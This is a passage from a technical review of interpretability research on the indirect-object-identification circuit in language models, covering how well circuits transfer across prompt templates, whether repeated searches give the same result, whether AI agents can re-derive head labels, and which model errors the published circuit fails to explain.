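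The known similarities between Mamba and the transformer circuit are limited to an early step that distinguishes repeated names and a late step that brings name information to the end of the prompt. Nobody has found a counterpart to S-inhibition in Mamba. It is still unknown what happens before layer 39, including what layer 15 does, and how the last eight layers turn layer 39's output into a prediction.

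## How far the result depends on prompts, tools and labels

If two analyses of the same model can find different circuits, an equally large difference between the circuits found in two models tells us little about how the models differ. In most of the replications, researchers analysed each model once, with one set of prompts and one method, so the results can't show how much the circuit found varies within a model. Several studies from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. In these studies, researchers changed the prompts, repeated the search, derived the head labels again, or tested the published circuit on the model's mistakes.

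### Testing a circuit on other templates

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote seven versions of the IOI task and searched for each version's circuit in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts per version, kept the highest-scoring 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on its own version and on others.

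Their score compares a circuit with the full model and with an empty circuit, in which every connection carries its value from an alternative prompt:

score = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (full model's − empty circuit's)

In an invented example, if the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit, the score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out connections that hurt performance.

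For each prompt version, the table gives the score of the circuit found for ordinary two-name prompts, with the names in either order. Next to it is the score of the circuit that the same search found for that version.

| Test prompts | Qwen: two-name circuit | Qwen: own circuit | Llama: two-name circuit | Llama: own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA (Mary and John, then John) | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
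| BABA (John and Mary, then John) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Letters ("Person X" and "Person Y") | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Three names, two of them repeated | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The two-name circuit works well on ABBA, BABA and passive sentences, but much less well on prompts with three names. The three-name circuits do work on two-name prompts, scoring 0.95 in Qwen and 0.98 in Llama. The three-name task therefore seems to need extra connections rather than a separate mechanism.

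Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure only if the borrowed circuit scores below the version's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they repeatedly drew two random samples from the same test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's score differed between them. The floors for IOI lie between 3 and 10 points, with a score of 1 equal to 100 points. Of the 21 pairs of versions they compared across the three models, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one direction and 4 in neither.

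The best evidence that a model handles two versions of the prompt differently is that each version's circuit fails on the other. This happened between names and letters in all three models, and between three-name and extra-sentence prompts in Llama. The letter prompts may be a different task for some heads. They end in "Person", which has already occurred several times, so an induction head at END could attend directly to the letters that followed earlier occurrences of the word. Even in these four pairs, the borrowed circuits score at least 0.56, so the two circuits in each pair must have a good deal in common.

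A low transfer score means that the selected connections aren't enough for the new prompts, but not that the heads have different roles, because the missing connections could feed the same heads by another route. The search may also have missed a better circuit. For example, in GPT-2 small, the circuit found for passive prompts scores only 0.52 on them, while the BABA circuit scores 0.85. Prompt difficulty can also affect the score. GPT-2 small gets only 60.8% of the three-name prompts right.

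High scores are also ambiguous, because one circuit can combine two mechanisms and still score well on each task. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts equally with a task of continuing repeated sequences, the resulting GPT-2 small circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit for repeated sequences alone had scored −0.47 on IOI. Most IOI studies pool ABBA and BABA prompts, which could hide a similar mixture.

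The method can matter more than the template. On two-name prompts in GPT-2 small, circuits of the same size score 0.07 when found with EAP, 0.73 with EAP-IG and 0.94 when researchers patch every connection. Patching every connection also reproduced the two-way failure between names and letters, so the approximations in EAP-IG didn't cause it.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer. To find what made each head attend to its target, they removed the contributions of earlier components, largest first, until the head stopped attending there. They counted the removed contributions as part of the circuit, then repeated the procedure on the heads those contributions came from.

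They then grouped prompts with similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly into ABBA and BABA groups. In Pythia 160M, they formed many smaller groups that corresponded to the template's wording. So the two models differ in which prompt changes alter their circuits, which a study with only one template would miss.

The split in GPT-2 small mainly affects the connections between heads. Head 9.9 acts as a name mover on both kinds of prompt, but very different signals direct it to the correct name. In BABA prompts, the correct name comes second, and four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of its descriptions for GPT-2 small passed a test against random text, so the split is better established than the explanation for it.

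This result fits the transfer scores. GPT-2 small's ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scores 0.85. The BABA circuit does almost as well as the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts. Comparisons of wiring between models should therefore use the same mix of name orders and templates for each model. The identity and role of heads depend less on the prompt mix, at least for head 9.9.

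### Running the search again

The noise floors above account for chance in the test prompts but not in the search. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two separate halves of the same version's prompts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, which gives one indication of how much the search varies. Circuits for ABBA, BABA and passive prompts overlapped about as much, with average similarities of 0.53 to 0.60 depending on the model. However, the halves contain fewer prompts, which probably makes their circuits less alike. Circuits for names and letters overlap less, at 0.30 to 0.39.

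Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task rather than IOI. The model reads five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers made one prompt set from each of four word-frequency bands, plus a control set that followed the word frequencies in Pythia's training text. For each set, they ran the circuit search three times with newly drawn words in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

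The comparison uses ACDC, a method that starts with every connection in the model and removes those that barely affect its predictions. The first two columns of numbers below give the Jaccard similarity of the connections.

| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Connections specific to one set: found in only one run | Connections shared by all five sets: found in all three runs |
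|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 87% | 82% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 87% | 71% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 89% | 60% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 59% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 90% | 57% |

Most connections that appear only in the circuit for rare words disappear when the researchers repeat the search with other rare words, so they may not be part of a special mechanism for rare words. Only about 1% of the connections specific to one set recurred in all three runs, whereas most of the shared connections did.

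These results add to the suspicion that part of the turnover Tigges and colleagues found between Pythia checkpoints was noise. Across two searches of the fully trained Pythia 160M, two-fifths of the connections found can appear in only one of the two circuits. The comparison is rough because Tigges and colleagues mostly tracked nodes, used EAP-IG and studied other tasks. The circuit also depends on the search method. On the copying task, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size had a similarity of only 0.28 to 0.60.

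### Can different connections implement one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues argue that ACDC can find different circuits for slightly different prompts even when the model works in the same way. If the model carries the same information along two routes, ACDC can remove either one, and a small change in the prompts may determine which it keeps.

Their transfer tests support this. Averaged within each model, a circuit from one run was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. Performance transferred even in Pythia 1.4B, where only 21% to 27% of a band's connections recurred in all three runs. Connections specific to one set helped 81% to 97% as much on the other sets as on that set. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets were enough to achieve almost all of the circuit's accuracy.

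To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

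The IOI results for names and letters fall between these extremes. Borrowed circuits lose 8 to 27 points, more than sampling of the test prompts explains, but they still do much of the task. This looks more like a partly shared mechanism than two separate ones. The defence is stronger for changes in word frequency, which leave the prompt's structure intact, than for changes in template.

Repeating circuit discovery therefore most weakens claims about exact connections and about whether a particular marginal head belongs to the circuit. Claims about roles are less affected. In the copying task, 85% to 100% of the previous-token and induction mechanism was in the shared part of the circuit. A connection missing from one Pythia model's IOI circuit is thus weak evidence that the model lacks the mechanism, especially after a single search.

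The result also depends on whether a test keeps individual connections or whole components. In Pythia 1.4B, keeping only the connections shared by all five sets gave 12% accuracy. When Makou and colleagues also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to about 97%. A list of heads can therefore seem to explain a behaviour even when the published connections between them account for little of it.

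### Deriving the labels again

Haklay and colleagues tested whether AI agents could work out the roles of heads in published circuits. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of heads and 20 prompts, but not the labels. For each head, the agent examined attention patterns, ran patching experiments and wrote new prompts to test its hypotheses. Claude then grouped the heads by role, and GPT-5 judged how well the explanations matched the published ones.

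The agent's explanations often but not consistently matched the published labels, including those for IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. A simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well. Some disagreements may be the agent's mistakes, but others exposed problems with the labels.

The clearest example of a doubtful label is head 2.6 in Pythia 160M, the only head labelled as a previous-token head in the published circuit. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show the expected pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from Pythia's training corpus. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Head 2.6 could still act as a previous-token head on IOI prompts, since measuring attention on ordinary text doesn't test its effect on the induction heads. But the label implies a more general behaviour than the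 evidence supports, and the match with GPT-2 small's previous-token heads depends on that label.

The agent's best grouping of Pythia 160M's heads also scored higher than the published one in the weight-swapping test (0.15 versus 0.10), but it was the best of fifteen attempts, so the difference may be luck.

Agreement with the original researchers is also an imperfect test of an agent, because the agent may have memorized their findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed the head numbers of GPT-2 small's three name movers and four S-inhibition heads. It also made mistakes, such as including 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorized the circuit too.

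The researchers tested whether memory explained the agent's performance by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little at first but fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent evidently used the experiments, although memory may also have helped it interpret noisy results. A retrained copy of GPT-2 small would be a better test because the published head numbers wouldn't apply, though Claude could still remember which roles to expect.

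These findings weaken claims about what individual heads do more than claims about which heads matter. Head 2.6 may well matter for IOI in Pythia 160M even if "previous-token head" is the wrong description of it.

### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues summarised the task as a simple algorithm: find the names in the prompt, remove any that repeat, and output the one that remains. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) tests this algorithm on prompts where it should fail. If "Mary was happy" comes between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to", both names repeat, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing to output. GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

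The extra-sentence prompts from Rai and colleagues also repeat Mary's name. GPT-2 small gets 68.4% of them right, while both larger models get at least 99.8%. So an extra mention can lower the small model's accuracy considerably, but not to the chance level that the algorithm would imply.

A small forum experiment in 2026 compared 128 pairs of prompts that differed only in the name of a place, such as "Mary Park" instead of "Cedar Park". The incidental "Mary" lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and forced-choice accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads placed just over half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

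This result is compatible with the roles in the published circuit, because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 as expected. But it contradicts the idea that any repeated name triggers suppression. When two names are repeated, some other input must help determine which one these heads attend to, perhaps the grammar of the sentence or how recently each name occurred. The experiment included no patching, so it can't identify that input.

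### Mistakes that the circuit doesn't make

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 1.348% of about 9 million BABA prompts, which cover every combination of the original names, places and objects. A circuit that explains how the model does the task should ideally explain these mistakes too. A commenter on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* argued that an explanation of good performance can ignore noise, but that explaining only the successes isn't enough for someone who wants to understand failures.

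Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the 26-head circuit with the full model on both kinds of prompt. They first replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, as in the original study. The circuit then chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit picked the correct one on the other 84.8% of the model's errors, which made it better at the task than the model.

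The result depends partly on how the researchers removed the other heads. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with three different names, instead of with averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and another automated method also reproduced correct answers much better than errors.

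Zhang, Geng and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. They restored 63 more outputs, each from a head at a particular position, using either other heads or the same heads at other positions. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

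The additions recovered 137 errors, and tracing these revealed two influences that the published circuit leaves out:

- **The object in the sentence.** Information about a word such as "bone" changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and they then direct the name movers to the wrong one. Putting the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information about the object with that for "snack" restored the correct answer on 107.
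- **Early processing of the correct name.** Five heads in the first layer change how strongly that name attracts attention from the name movers. Putting the resulting keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

These findings mainly weaken claims that all the circuit's connections are known. The S-inhibition heads and name movers keep their roles when the model makes a mistake, but they receive inputs that the original description omits. The second influence also acts through the name movers' keys, a route that the path patching in GPT-2 Medium didn't test. Zhang, Geng and colleagues ran the IOI test only on GPT-2 small, so we don't know whether the circuits described in Pythia or other models fail to account for errors in the same way. Comparing two models' mistakes on the same prompts would be a stricter test of whether they share a circuit than comparing their accuracy.
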